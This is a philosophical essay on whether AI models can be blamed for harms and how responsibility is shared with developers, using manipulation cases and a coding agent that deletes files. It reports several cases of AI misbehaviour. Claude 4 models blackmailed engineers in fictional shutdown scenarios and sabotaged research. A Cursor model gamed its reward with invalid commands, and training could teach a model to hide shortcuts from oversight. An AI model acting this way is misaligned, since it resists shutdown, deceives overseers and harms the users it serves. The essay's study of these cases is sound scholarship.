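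This is a good objection to Sparrow's case for keeping such weapons out of war, but it doesn't show that the robot is to blame. If a car crashes because its brakes are bad, you can incapacitate it by taking it off the road and rehabilitate it by fitting new brakes, but nobody thinks the car was responsible for the crash. If an army can get most of the benefits of punishment without anyone deserving it, the responsibility gap still exists, though it may be less harmful than Sparrow thought.

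### Machine guilt

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, the philosopher Zac Cogley argues that a robot could deserve blame without being able to suffer. Human guilt is unpleasant, but when other people blame us, it also leads us to reconsider how we saw the situation and to act differently next time. Cogley thinks future military robots will need something that corrects their errors as guilt corrects ours, which he calls "machine guilt". A robot has machine guilt when it represents that it has done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and these representations cause it to change how it evaluates similar actions. The robot does not have to feel anything or even be conscious.

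Cogley thinks someone deserves blame when blaming them can serve its purpose, which is to mark an act as wrong and seek the wrongdoer's acknowledgment of this. A robot with machine guilt could acknowledge it by telling its critics that it was revising its representations. Cogley accepts that if nothing can harm a robot, nothing may count as punishing it. He therefore uses "punishment*" for destroying or disabling a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. If punishment* lacks only the satisfaction of hurting the wrongdoer, he thinks we should be suspicious of our wish for that satisfaction.

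Cogley describes robots that do not yet exist, with moral abilities limited to one field such as combat. Today's language models mostly lack machine guilt because their weights don't change when a user blames them, though an external memory or regular retraining could fix this. But models can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Cursor's coding model learned to avoid a penalty by issuing invalid commands, which is more like a child learning not to get caught than like guilt.

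The definition also has a problem. A spam filter changes its evaluations when you report a mistake, and an engineer could make it treat some mistakes as more serious than others. Cogley would presumably say that the filter does not represent anything as morally wrong. But then we need to know what it takes for a machine to represent something as wrong, which brings back Keshet's question about meaning.

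### The objective attitude

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson distinguished two ways of dealing with other people. Usually we respond to their good or ill will with what he called reactive attitudes, such as gratitude and resentment. But sometimes we take the objective attitude and see someone as a person to manage, train, treat or avoid. Parents do this when they punish a toddler to help the child learn, rather than because they think the child deserves it.

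Some philosophers think that AI systems are exempt from responsibility in all three moral senses. On this view, nothing is attributable to current AI systems because they care about nothing, and any values they seem to have belong to the people who designed them. Answerability requires judgment. An AI system may explain how it reached its output, but a justification has to appeal to standards that make the output right. Accountability requires the ability to take other people's interests into account, because anger is fitting only if someone has shown too little regard for them. It also requires the ability to understand the victim's complaint. Psychopaths may be unable to do this, but they would be exempt only from accountability, since we still think badly of their characters and expect reasons from them.

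The conclusion about accountability seems right for current models, because we have no good evidence that they understand a complaint as more than text to respond to. The conclusion about attributability is less secure, because it assumes that nothing in an AI system amounts to caring, which Altehenger and colleagues deny. A system could also have values even if it got them from its designers.

### Blame or quality control?

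In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask what purposes blame serves and whether it can serve them when the target is an AI system. They think blaming an AI system can't provide retribution but can change behavior, because human supervisors can reprogram a system after complaints and some future systems may learn from complaints directly. Blame also has uses that don't depend on the target. People protest against dictators who will never hear of it, and they discuss the wrongs of slaveholders who died long ago. Similarly, pedestrians could protest against a self-driving car that puts its passengers' time before pedestrians' safety, and so show one another that their safety matters.

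The coding agent's victims and owners can respond to it in many of the ways that Kauppinen calls relational blame. The customer can stop trusting it with her files. The deployer can confine it to one folder or take away its power to delete, and the developer can retrain it, whether or not the agent understands anything.

Reactive blame is much more doubtful, because it involves demanding a response. An apology has value because the person making it undertakes to do better. The agent that deleted 48,000 files did apologize, but each run soon ends, and unless someone changes the model or its instructions, the next run will be just as likely to delete files. Altehenger and Menges also doubt that current chatbots can ask for forgiveness. As for desert, there is no good reason to think that the agent deserves to lose anything or would mind the loss.

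But withdrawing trust is not always blame, as the case of the father with dementia showed. If the deletions are only noise, restricting the agent is quality control, like replacing a hard disk that sometimes fails.

If the deletions follow a pattern of disregard, the customer has reason to keep the agent away from her email too, because it may sacrifice her interests there, and it makes sense for her to think badly of it. This is blame in the attributability sense, provided that the agent's states are enough like attitudes. But it is less than relational blame between friends, since a friend can notice that you have stopped trusting him, protest that you are being unfair, and try to regain your trust.

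A model's character can therefore fill the attributability part of the gap, because the harm can reveal the character of a particular agent, the model. It does not fill the accountability part, which is what worried Sparrow. Blaming the model adds nothing to the developer's quality control, since the developer would retrain it either way.

Blaming an AI may even do harm. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, warns that the more we treat AI as a moral agent, the more easily the people who build it can avoid responsibility. The pedestrians in the example could have protested to the company that set the car's priorities, and the company is also more likely than the car to change them.

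### Making AI systems into persons

Another approach is to make AI systems subject to sanctions without first settling whether they deserve them. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates legal personhood from moral agency, since states and businesses can already have legal rights and duties. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) imagines people treating an AI agent first as an artifact, then as a minor, and only later as a responsible individual.

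The most detailed proposal is *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate and assign as needed. Its main example is an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the agent causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. Maritime law has long had a similar problem with ships whose owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. It lets people sue the ship itself, which a court can seize and sell if the owners don't appear.

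In ancient Rome, an owner could give a slave a fund to trade with, the *peculium*, and was liable for the slave's business only up to the fund's value. Leibo and colleagues suggest that AI agents could similarly hold registered capital or insurance to pay for damage. Authorities could also require agents to register, and could revoke the registration of those that cause harm. An agent with property has something to lose, so sanctions might deter it. But an agent might escape them by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, much as a dishonest businessman closes an indebted company and opens another.

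Such a fund could pay the customer for her lost files, but it would settle only liability and leave the responsibility gap unchanged. If the agent has an owner, the owner probably put up the money and bears the loss. A cap on liability could also protect the companies that Wasserziehr is worried about.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that if the purpose of accountability is to maintain or improve society, only humans should count as moral agents. Leibo and colleagues also judge accountability by its usefulness, so the disagreement is largely about when it is useful to sanction a machine. Sanctioning a responsible human or company will usually do more good than sanctioning the machine, so the case for sanctioning the machine is strongest when no responsible human or company can be found.

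*Artificial Persons* (2026) defends a more ambitious kind of personhood. In *Political Liberalism*, the philosopher John Rawls described persons as having two moral powers, a sense of justice and a conception of what is good in life. The paper argues that an AI system could in principle have both without being able to feel anything. If so, Sparrow is wrong that a machine must be able to suffer to be a full moral person. But the coding agent's tendency to disregard users is not evidence of a sense of justice, so its bad character alone would not qualify it as a person in this sense.

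Sanctions on individual agents also fit poorly with a character-based account. Leibo and colleagues use "agent" to mean a particular system with its own history, data and tools, and many agents can run on one underlying model. If the tendency to delete files comes from the model's weights, revoking one agent's registration leaves it in all the others. Leibo and colleagues describe one scheme in which the other agents carry on as normal, and another in which the agent's supervisors, its organization and later agents of the same lineage also face consequences. The second scheme comes closer to the source of the harm, but only retraining or withdrawing the model would remove the tendency.

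## Whether a designed character belongs to the model or to its makers

The relocation objection is based on the fact that developers give a model its tendencies and only they can retrain or withdraw it. If the coding agent deletes a customer's files because it has too little regard for users, it got that way during training, so blaming its character may just be a roundabout way of blaming the people who trained it.

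Hume considered the same problem with God in place of the developer. In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, he argued that people's actions follow from their characters and circumstances as regularly as physical events follow from their causes. A critic could then trace a murder to the murderer's character, that character to its own causes, and so on back to the creator of the world. Hume compares this creator to a man who "fired a mine", meaning that he set off gunpowder in a tunnel under a wall. The man is responsible for the explosion however long his fuse was. The comparison applies even more strongly to God, who would be neither ignorant nor powerless. So either no human action is really wicked, because a perfectly good being caused them all, or God is guilty of the wicked ones.

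Hume answers the first possibility with psychology. Telling a man with gout that his pain contributes to the perfection of the universe won't comfort him, and telling a robbery victim the same about his loss won't stop him from resenting the robber. Hume calls it a mystery how God could cause every crime without being guilty of any, and he thinks human reason is unfit to solve it.

Hume was probably being polite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant that a God who created the world would deserve some of the blame for the evil in it. But he also writes that God would be accountable and man would not, and the encyclopedia entry objects that this does not follow. The claim also contradicts his own theory, in which a vicious character arouses blame in anyone who considers it, regardless of what made it vicious. Hume should have concluded that the creator and the murderer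 are both guilty, and that the creator's guilt does not reduce the murderer's.

Hume's reply leaves two problems unsolved. First, people would go on blaming the robber whatever they believed about God, but that doesn't show that they would be right to. Second, the reply works for robbers because we already treat them as proper targets of blame. We don't blame a fuse for an explosion, and the reply gives us no way to decide whether a trained model is more like the robber or the fuse.

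The relocation objection can be set out without God.

1. A character-based account blames a model for a harmful output because the output came from the model's dispositions.
2. The model had no say in those dispositions. The developer chose the training data, the rewards and the tests that the model had to pass before release.
3. If one agent gives another its dispositions, and the second agent has no say in them, then the first agent is responsible for what the second does because of them, and the second is not.
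4. The developer is therefore responsible for the harmful output, and the model is not.

More evidence that an output was in character strengthens this argument, because it shows more clearly that the output came from something the developer made. The argument can be made without Sparrow's definition of autonomy, which excluded agents that act from their own nature. It does depend on the third step, which philosophers have tested with stories about manipulated people.

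### Ernie, Plum and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a goddess named Diana who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. She knows enough about both to work out which arrangement of atoms in a zygote (a fertilized egg) would lead to the event. She creates that zygote in a woman named Mary, and it grows into a man named Ernie. Diana does nothing more to him. Ernie has excellent self-control, and thirty years later he thinks a matter over, judges that a certain action is best, and does it. His action brings about the event Diana wanted.

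Suppose the action is a murder. Many people feel that Ernie is not to blame, because Diana determined what he would do before he was born. But in a deterministic universe, the past determines what everyone else does too, although nobody planned it. If Ernie is not to blame and the planning makes no difference to responsibility, then nobody in such a universe is to blame for anything. Compatibilists reject this conclusion, so they must either find a relevant difference between Ernie and other people or accept that Ernie is to blame, and Mele expects them to choose the second option.

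Derk Pereboom argues for a similar conclusion in smaller steps. In each of his four cases, a man named Plum kills someone named White for selfish reasons, though he could have responded to moral reasons in different circumstances. In the first case, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain directly to make him reason selfishly. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason this way. In the third, his family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic universe. Pereboom sees no difference between any case and the next that could make Plum responsible in one and not in the other. So if Plum is not to blame in the first case, he is not to blame in the fourth.

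Another of Mele's cases is about brainwashing. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her equally talented colleague Beth has thought hard about how to live and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and fully approves of her new life when she reflects on it.

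Harry Frankfurt thinks Beth can be responsible for acting on her new values. On his theory, responsibility depends on how an agent's mind is arranged now. If you identify with the desires that move you, you are responsible for acting on them, wherever they came from. He points out that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, sometimes radically. Watson agrees, because he can't see why another person's plan should take away your freedom if natural causes could make you exactly the same without doing so.

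Others think history matters. Mele holds that Beth lacks autonomy with respect to her new values, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to control her own mental life. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that people are responsible for an act only if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. On their view, we make such a process our own by taking responsibility for it, which children learn to do as their parents begin to treat them as fair targets of blame.

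Fischer thinks that Plum in the second case and Ernie are both responsible. The neuroscientists who control Plum as an adult replace his way of making decisions with one that isn't his. But when they program him at the beginning of his life, there is nothing yet to replace, and the way of making decisions they give him becomes his own as he grows up. Pereboom finds it unprincipled to let Plum's responsibility depend on whether the programming happened a few seconds or forty years before the murder. Fischer can reply that it depends on whether there was already somebody to override, and that the length of time is only a sign of that. This explains why Beth's case is so disturbing, since she had an earlier self who would have objected to the change and Ernie did not.

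A language model resembles Ernie in some ways and Beth in others. Developers first train it to predict a vast amount of text, which lets it produce many characters but gives it no settled one. When they then train it to behave as a particular assistant, they aren't overriding an established character. But when researchers retrained GPT-4o on insecure code and it began to give malicious advice, the change was more like Beth's. On Fischer's view, the retrained model might have an excuse that the original lacked. Who has that excuse is hard to say, because Beth is the same woman before and after her change, while OpenAI's original model kept working unchanged. The retrained copy could just as well count as a new agent that had been malicious from the start.

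### Comparing designed machines with manipulated people

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), think that robots are like Beth. Arguments against blaming robots usually point to something robots lack, such as consciousness or emotions, which engineers can always promise to add later. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore imagine a robot that has everything such arguments require, including consciousness, emotions, and critical reflection on its values. They still think it is not responsible, because other agents gave it its "character".

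They expect the objection that genes and upbringing give people their characters too. They answer that the kind of influence matters, and so does whether a person can get rid of what it produced. They describe the son of a tyrannical soldier who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After two years of killing, he begins to doubt what he is doing, goes through a crisis, and becomes a peace activist. They argue that a robot can't do this, because it needs a goal, such as maximizing a reward, before it can learn anything. An engineer has to supply that goal, which guides everything the robot learns later and which the robot can't get rid of.

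This test may rule out human responsibility too, because people also have motives they can't shed. The soldier's son gave up his father's values, but he could not have given up hunger, fear of pain or the wish for company, and these guided much of what he learned. Hakli and Mäkelä can't reply that evolution, unlike an engineer, is not an agent, because they accept Mele's view that an influence can undermine autonomy even if no agent is behind it. So they would need to explain why our evolved motives don't excuse us.

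Their account of learning also fits language models only in part. Training uses rewards to adjust a model, and the model may end up with a goal other than reward, if it has goals at all. Cursor rewarded its coding model for good work, and the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. But in another way, language models fit the account better than robots do. A language model's weights are fixed during use, so it can't lose *any* of its tendencies then, however much it writes about regretting them.

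In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) compares machines with companies, which people also design for a purpose and which most of us are willing to blame. He distinguishes between limiting what someone can do and controlling what they want. Suppose X secretly arranges things so that Y can only choose between different ways of hurting Z. Y may still be to blame, because Y may want to hurt Z anyway. But if X has tampered with Y's mind so that Y can't think of doing anything else, Y is not to blame. Courtenage thinks designing a machine is like tampering with Y's mind, because the design determines what the machine will aim at and how it will choose.

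He rejects two ways a machine might escape. A person who rolls a die to decide whom to hurt is responsible because he chose to use the die, but if a machine chooses at random, its designers chose that method for it. A machine that rewrites its own program doesn't escape either, because it decides what to rewrite on the basis of its original design. A company does escape, because its human members can change its policies and have values the founders didn't design.

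But Courtenage allows an exception for what he calls weak design. Suppose engineers give a robot only the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself. They give it a general definition of happiness so that it can recognize happiness in others, but the robot must learn how to make people happy. The engineers' influence may then be so weak that the robot has enough freedom to be responsible. Courtenage doesn't say how weak the influence must be. That would be difficult to specify, because even a very general goal can tightly control a machine that pursues it in everything it does, and a long list of detailed rules may still leave a machine free in every situation they don't cover.

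Some philosophers reply to Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, and that the theories differ only in how engineers would have to design them. On Frankfurt's theory, engineers would need to build an agent that identifies with its own motives. On Fischer's, they could design the agent's character from the start, but if they overrode it later, the agent would have an excuse. The reply seems right that such agents are possible, but it doesn't show that anyone has built one, and it would be very hard to build one that meets the stricter theories.

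*Artificial Moral Agency*, a thesis on whether machines can be responsible, defends one of the strictest conditions on responsibility, called Agentless Sources. Under this rule, you are not responsible for an action if its *causal source* is something another agent did. The causal source is the cause most reliably connected with the action across many circumstances. If you decide to go home, your decision is normally the causal source of your going, because you would have stayed if you had decided to stay. But if a determined kidnapper would have taken you home whatever you decided, the kidnapper is the causal source.

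The idea comes from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who did not limit it to other agents. Hannah Tierney and David Glick objected with the case of a distracted driver who hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole might be the causal source of the crash, but the driver is surely still to blame. Agentless Sources avoids this problem because a pothole isn't an agent.

Under this rule, Ernie is not responsible, because Diana's choice of atoms is the causal source of what he does. The rule still holds ordinary people responsible, because their parents don't control them in this way. Parents don't select their child's genes, and evolved drives and the child's own reasoning later compete with the parents' influence. The thesis concludes that no current AI system is responsible under the rule, since nothing in a machine competes with its designers' influence. Engineers might get around this by letting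 machines evolve. They could also choose a machine's desires at random, though the result probably wouldn't be a coherent agent.

| View | Is Beth responsible after the brainwashing? | Is Ernie responsible? | Is an ordinary adult in a deterministic universe responsible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frankfurt and Watson | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fischer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agentless Sources | No | No | Yes |
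| Pereboom | No | No | No |

A machine with all the mental capacities of an adult would be in the same position as Ernie. The relocation objection therefore requires a view on which Ernie is excused and the rest of us are not. Agentless Sources is the only such view in the table.

The weakness of Agentless Sources is that it has to treat identical agents differently. Mele imagines a Beth whose values change because she passes through a strange electrical field. Under the thesis, she can be responsible if the field was natural, but not if somebody arranged it. Her mind is the same in both cases, and she knows nothing about the field in either. Fischer finds it unclear why an agent at the start of the causal chain should matter at all, especially one who didn't intend the result. Whether somebody arranged the field matters a great deal for deciding who else is to blame, but it is harder to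 see why it should change what we think of Beth.

### How developers shape a model's character

Diana knows exactly what Ernie will do and intends him to do it. Developers have a lot of influence over their models, but they know and intend much less than Diana does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) provides the clearest evidence of both points. It investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down.

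Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause of this behavior was a gap in Anthropic's safety training, rather than training that had accidentally rewarded it. Almost all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. When the model had tools and was put in a dramatic story about an AI facing shutdown, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In a related test where the AI could sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

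The researchers then tried to remove the tendency from Claude Sonnet 4. In their tests, the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

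The most effective training data for its size consisted of conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. Training on these conversations reduced the misbehavior almost to zero, although giving advice in a chat is very different from acting alone with access to a company's email. It also improved the model's behavior in a broader set of tests. Most of the effect depended on one step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's principles more closely. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent.

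This supports the relocation objection in one respect. Whether the model would blackmail someone depended on how its developers edited a fairly small set of conversations about other people's problems. Few parents have that much influence on a child's character, and none can raise the same child again without one lesson to see what difference it makes.

The experiment weakens the comparison with Diana in another respect. The tendency to blackmail apparently came from thousands of writers who had never heard of Claude, and Anthropic did not want it. We would not blame a model's blackmail on a novelist who once wrote about a murderous computer. We might blame Anthropic for leaving a gap in Claude's training, but that is more like blaming parents for neglect than blaming Diana for her plan.

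The claim that a model has no say in its own dispositions is also slightly too strong, because Claude wrote and revised much of the advice that Anthropic used to train it. In Mele's theory, it matters whether you arranged an influence on yourself, as when you ask a friend to hide your cigarettes. But Claude was following the researchers' instructions and had no say in how they used the results, so this was at most a very limited kind of self-improvement.

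Training can also create a bad tendency that nobody wanted, as it did with Cursor's coding model. If a developer penalizes a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty accidentally also applies to the reasoning the model writes before answering, the model might learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them. Anyone who judged it by its written reasoning would think it had improved.

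If a person became this secretive, we would say their character had got worse. The developer caused the change without intending it, and theories of manipulation disagree about such cases. The philosopher Robyn Waller thinks that another agent's influence reduces your blame only if that agent intended you to act as you did. On her view, the developer's mistake would not excuse the model. Agentless Sources holds that intentions are irrelevant, so the mistake would excuse the model as much as a deliberate plan would.

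Most of the harms that worry Matthias and Sparrow are also unintended, since developers rarely want their models to harm users. So if Waller is right, the comparison with manipulation fails in most of the cases where someone might want to use it. But the model may still be exempt from blame for other reasons. The developer may also still be to blame, since people can be to blame for careless accidents, depending on what they could have foreseen.

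Anthropic compares its work to raising a person. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Its main author, Amanda Askell, told Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, that developers should at least teach models to be good "in the same way we teach people to be good". The constitution plays a central part in training. Anthropic writes in it that its content "directly shapes" Claude's behavior, but also warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

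In the version it published in January 2026, Anthropic also says it hopes that Claude's choices can be its own despite the training, because everyone's character comes from somewhere. It hopes that Claude's actions and attitudes will form a coherent, rational whole that Claude endorses. This is close to Frankfurt's theory, on which a character can be yours no matter who gave it to you.

But this is a hope, and the evidence on whether Claude meets this standard is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on documents about the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. If these answers are reliable, the models had not completely identified with the character Anthropic wanted them to have. Endorsement would also be weak evidence here, because a company that can train a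 model to have certain values can presumably train it to approve of them. Beth's case is hard because she too approves of her new values.

The comparison with parents has another limit. When children grow up, they meet other people, form their own opinions, and sometimes reject what their parents taught them, as the soldier's son did. This is a large part of why we stop blaming parents for what their children do. A released model with fixed weights doesn't develop this way. Its developer can also keep testing it, retrain it or withdraw it, which parents of adults can't do. So even if a model's character is its own, its developer doesn't have the parents' excuse.

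### Whether blame is a fixed sum

Some arguments about responsibility assume that there is only so much blame for a harm, so that more for one party leaves less for the other. It seems natural, for example, to conclude that if a developer is to blame for a model's harmful character, the model is not. Sparrow makes the same assumption but reasons in the opposite direction when he says that the more autonomous a weapon becomes, the less fair it is to blame the commander.

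One person's blame for a wrong doesn't usually reduce another's. If a woman pays a killer to murder her husband, she and the killer are each fully to blame for the murder. Neither can reduce their share by pointing to what the other did. If her brother helped to plan it, he is to blame too, but the other two are no less to blame than before. Similarly, under an English statute of 1861, a court can punish someone who helps with or encourages a serious crime as if they had committed it themselves.

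Compensation, unlike blame, is a fixed sum. If the customer's lost files were worth $10,000, the more the developer pays her, the less the deployer has to. This may be one reason people think of blame as something to divide up. Another is that when many people contribute to a disaster, as at Zeebrugge, each may deserve only a little blame. But that is because each did only a little wrong. If one of the crew had deliberately sunk the ship, the others' carelessness would not have made him less guilty.

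Sometimes all the blame for an act belongs to the person who arranged it rather than the person who carried it out. Suppose a man fills a syringe with poison and tells a nurse that it contains a patient's medicine. If the nurse injects it and the patient dies, he is to blame and she isn't. But she is innocent because she didn't know about the poison, not because he is guilty. She would be equally innocent if the poison had got into the syringe through a factory accident that was nobody's fault.

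Corrupting parents are a harder test because they shape the character of the person who does the harm. Suppose a father teaches his son to despise foreigners, and at thirty the son beats one up. Most of us would blame both. We might blame the son somewhat less than a man who had every chance to learn better, and this can look as if the father has taken on some of the son's blame. *Artificial Moral Agency* goes further and suggests that someone indoctrinated from birth by their parents or a cult will probably not be responsible for many of their actions.

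We can test whether the father's guilt excuses the son by comparing the son with another man who has the same hatred and the same ability to question it, but who grew up among people who are long dead and never meant to teach him anything. If blame were a fixed sum, this man would bear all of it and be more to blame than the son, which seems wrong. If we excuse either man, it is because his upbringing made it very hard for him to see that foreigners matter, and this is equally true of both. Someone who accepts Agentless Sources could still insist that the two men differ, but only if the father controlled his son so thoroughly that the son's own reasoning hardly mattered, and few parents have that much control.

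Deery and Nahmias allow that an action can occasionally have two equally strong causal sources, and that the agents may then share responsibility. On Hume's theory, responsibility can routinely be shared, because we can disapprove of the son for his cruelty and of the father for instilling it without deciding how much of the cruelty belongs to each.

The relocation objection is therefore right that developers can be to blame for a model's character, but its conclusion that the character isn't the model's doesn't follow. The coding agent can have a real disregard for users, which makes it reasonable to distrust the agent, and this doesn't reduce the developer's blame for producing that disregard or for releasing the agent anyway.

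Sparrow's commander can't escape blame just because the weapon made its own decision. People who hire killers also rely on the decisions of others, and we don't excuse them for it. The commander needs an excuse of his own, such as that he couldn't have known what the weapon might do. The model needs its own excuse too. It is not a proper target of resentment or punishment as long as it can't understand what anyone holds against it, and that would be true even if nobody had designed it.

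## What developers answer for when they know the tendency

The developer of the coding agent could not have known whose files the agent would delete, but it knew that the agent had deleted files in 3 of 1,000 test runs. Matthias considers this kind of knowledge only in a footnote. He grants that people can predict a learning machine statistically, and gives the example that 97 percent of elevators run within 1 percent of their best performance. But such a figure does not guarantee that the machine will make no errors, so he calls it "not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

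Matthias expects too much of the error rate. A candle maker has no guarantee that none of its candles will explode, yet he holds the maker responsible for one that does. He also clears the programmer of the cancer classifier because it very rarely misses a cancer, and he explains that society accepts such a system because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. He should therefore also let a high error rate count against a programmer.

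### Three thousand deletions

If the agent deletes files in 0.3 percent of runs, the expected number of deletions in n runs is 0.003 × n, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.997^n.

| Runs | Deletions to expect | Chance of at least one | Likely range (about 95 percent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.3 | 26% | 0 to 2 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 95% | 0 to 7 |
| 10,000 | 30 | over 99.99% | 20 to 41 |
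| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | practically certain | 2,890 to 3,110 |

Over a million runs, luck has so little effect that a developer who knew the exact rate could predict the total number of deletions to within about 4 percent. This developer knows the rate only roughly, because its test was consistent with anything from 0.06 to 0.87 percent, or about 600 to 8,700 deletions in a million runs. It can't say how many customers will lose files, but it can be practically certain that some will. Even at the lowest of these rates, the chance of no deletions in 10,000 runs is only about 1 in 400.

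Not knowing who the victim will be is a poor excuse. A dairy that knows bacteria have got into 3 of every 1,000 bottles can't excuse itself to a customer who falls ill by saying it didn't know she would get one of them.

The developer may also know when the agent tends to delete files, not just how often. Suppose further tests confirm that it does so in about three out of five runs in which the disk fills up, and hardly ever otherwise. The developer can then predict most deletions from the state of the disk. This comes much closer to the ability that Matthias thinks the maker of a learning machine lacks, which is to predict what the machine will do in a given situation. A developer can therefore study a model's character and use what it learns to prevent harm, and its own excuse for that harm weakens as it learns more.

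### Creating a risk, leaving it in place and causing a loss

A developer can be responsible for creating a risk, for failing to reduce it, and for a particular customer's loss. The developer's knowledge of the tendency is a stronger reason to hold it responsible for some of these than for others.

The developer exposed its customers to a risk it knew about by releasing the agent. This makes the developer answerable, because any customer can ask why it sold an agent it had seen delete files. But being answerable does not yet show that the developer did anything wrong. Car makers know that people will die in their cars, and we don't blame them merely for selling cars. The developer may also have a good answer, for example that programmers lose files more often without the agent, and that it told its customers about the test results.

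Knowledge counts most heavily against a developer that could easily have reduced the risk. Suppose the developer could make the agent ask before deleting anything. If the question came up in one run in ten and took five seconds to answer, customers would spend about 140 hours answering it over a million runs. Without the question, if customers lose an eight-hour working day to each of the 3,000 deletions, they lose 24,000 hours. A developer that had never seen the agent delete anything might reasonably have thought the question a nuisance, but one that knew of the tendency could not.

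It is more controversial whether the developer is also to blame for a particular customer's loss, and not only for its general policy. But it would be odd if the developer were to blame for the 3,000 deletions together and for none of them individually. The customer can also reasonably complain that she lost her files because the developer was careless, and not just that it was careless.

However, she can complain of this only if it is true. Suppose the question would have prevented only two thirds of the deletions, because some customers click "yes" without reading. Then about 1,000 of the 3,000 customers would have lost their files anyway. Leaving out the question does not make those losses the developer's fault, and often nobody can tell which ones they are.

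Developers cannot protect themselves by not testing, because ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it. A developer that sells a coding agent without checking whether it deletes files is to blame for not knowing, like the man who threw away the treadmill's instruction booklet unread.

### How many errors are too many

Whether the developer should have released the agent depends partly on what error rate is acceptable. Simpson and Müller (2015) base their reply to Sparrow on this question in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*.

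Simpson and Müller agree with Sparrow that an agent with some autonomy can create a responsibility gap. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered James Bulger, a British toddler. Simpson and Müller think nobody was fully responsible for his death if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But the parents had not given the boys a task that required more competence than the boys had. Someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and stays at home is negligent, and is responsible for what happens on the road, even if the learner can almost drive. Simpson and Müller think the same is true of people who send an almost autonomous robot to war.

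Simpson and Müller do find another gap, which they explain using the example of a bridge. An engineer has to build it to withstand certain loads, temperatures and earthquakes. They call the required degree of reliability the *tolerance level*. Setting it means weighing the cost of a stronger bridge against the value of the bridge, the expected cost of a collapse, and who would bear that cost. If the bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses because a driver took a 7-ton truck over it despite a 5-ton limit, the driver is to blame. But if rain that comes once in 300 years brings the bridge down, perhaps nobody is to blame, because building for such a flood would have wasted money needed for other things.

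For some products, we can't tell from a single failure whether the product is good enough. Suppose the malaria drug mefloquine is acceptable only if it causes hallucinations in no more than 1 in 1,000 patients. When a patient named Andy hallucinates, we need to know how many others did to judge whether the drug is too dangerous. If the rate is within the limit, the company is not blameworthy, because morality did not require it to do better. Simpson and Müller still call the company responsible, and think it may owe Andy compensation, because it sold something it knew could cause serious harm.

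On this view, Matthias has it backwards. For products like drugs and coding agents, we cannot answer the question of blame *without* statistics.

If the tolerance level for coding agents were 1 deletion in 100 runs, the developer's test would show with reasonable confidence that its agent met the standard. If the level were 1 in 1,000, the test would not show whether the agent met it, because the true rate could be higher or lower than that. The developer would then need to run more tests, and we could blame it for releasing the agent without them.

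Simpson and Müller give public authorities the job of setting the tolerance level and licensing only systems that meet it. Engineers must build to that standard, and users must keep the system within the conditions it was designed for. Authorities that fail to regulate can also be to blame. But the tolerance level is ultimately a moral standard, so a company cannot make an error rate acceptable by announcing it, and a government can set the legal standard too low. If an engineer builds to a legal standard that is too low and has no reason to know this, Simpson and Müller hold the public responsible.

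This works well for bridges, but as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci objected, people still dispute what reasonable care means for AI. If no authority has set a figure, the developer has to decide for itself how many lost files are too many, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

Simpson and Müller propose two conditions for autonomous weapons. The weapons must put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that risk must be as low as technology allows. To explain why a low total number of deaths is not enough, they use an example in which 20 million people each face a small risk of dying, with figures partly taken from the philosopher James Lenman.

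| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Move risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| Protect half completely | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

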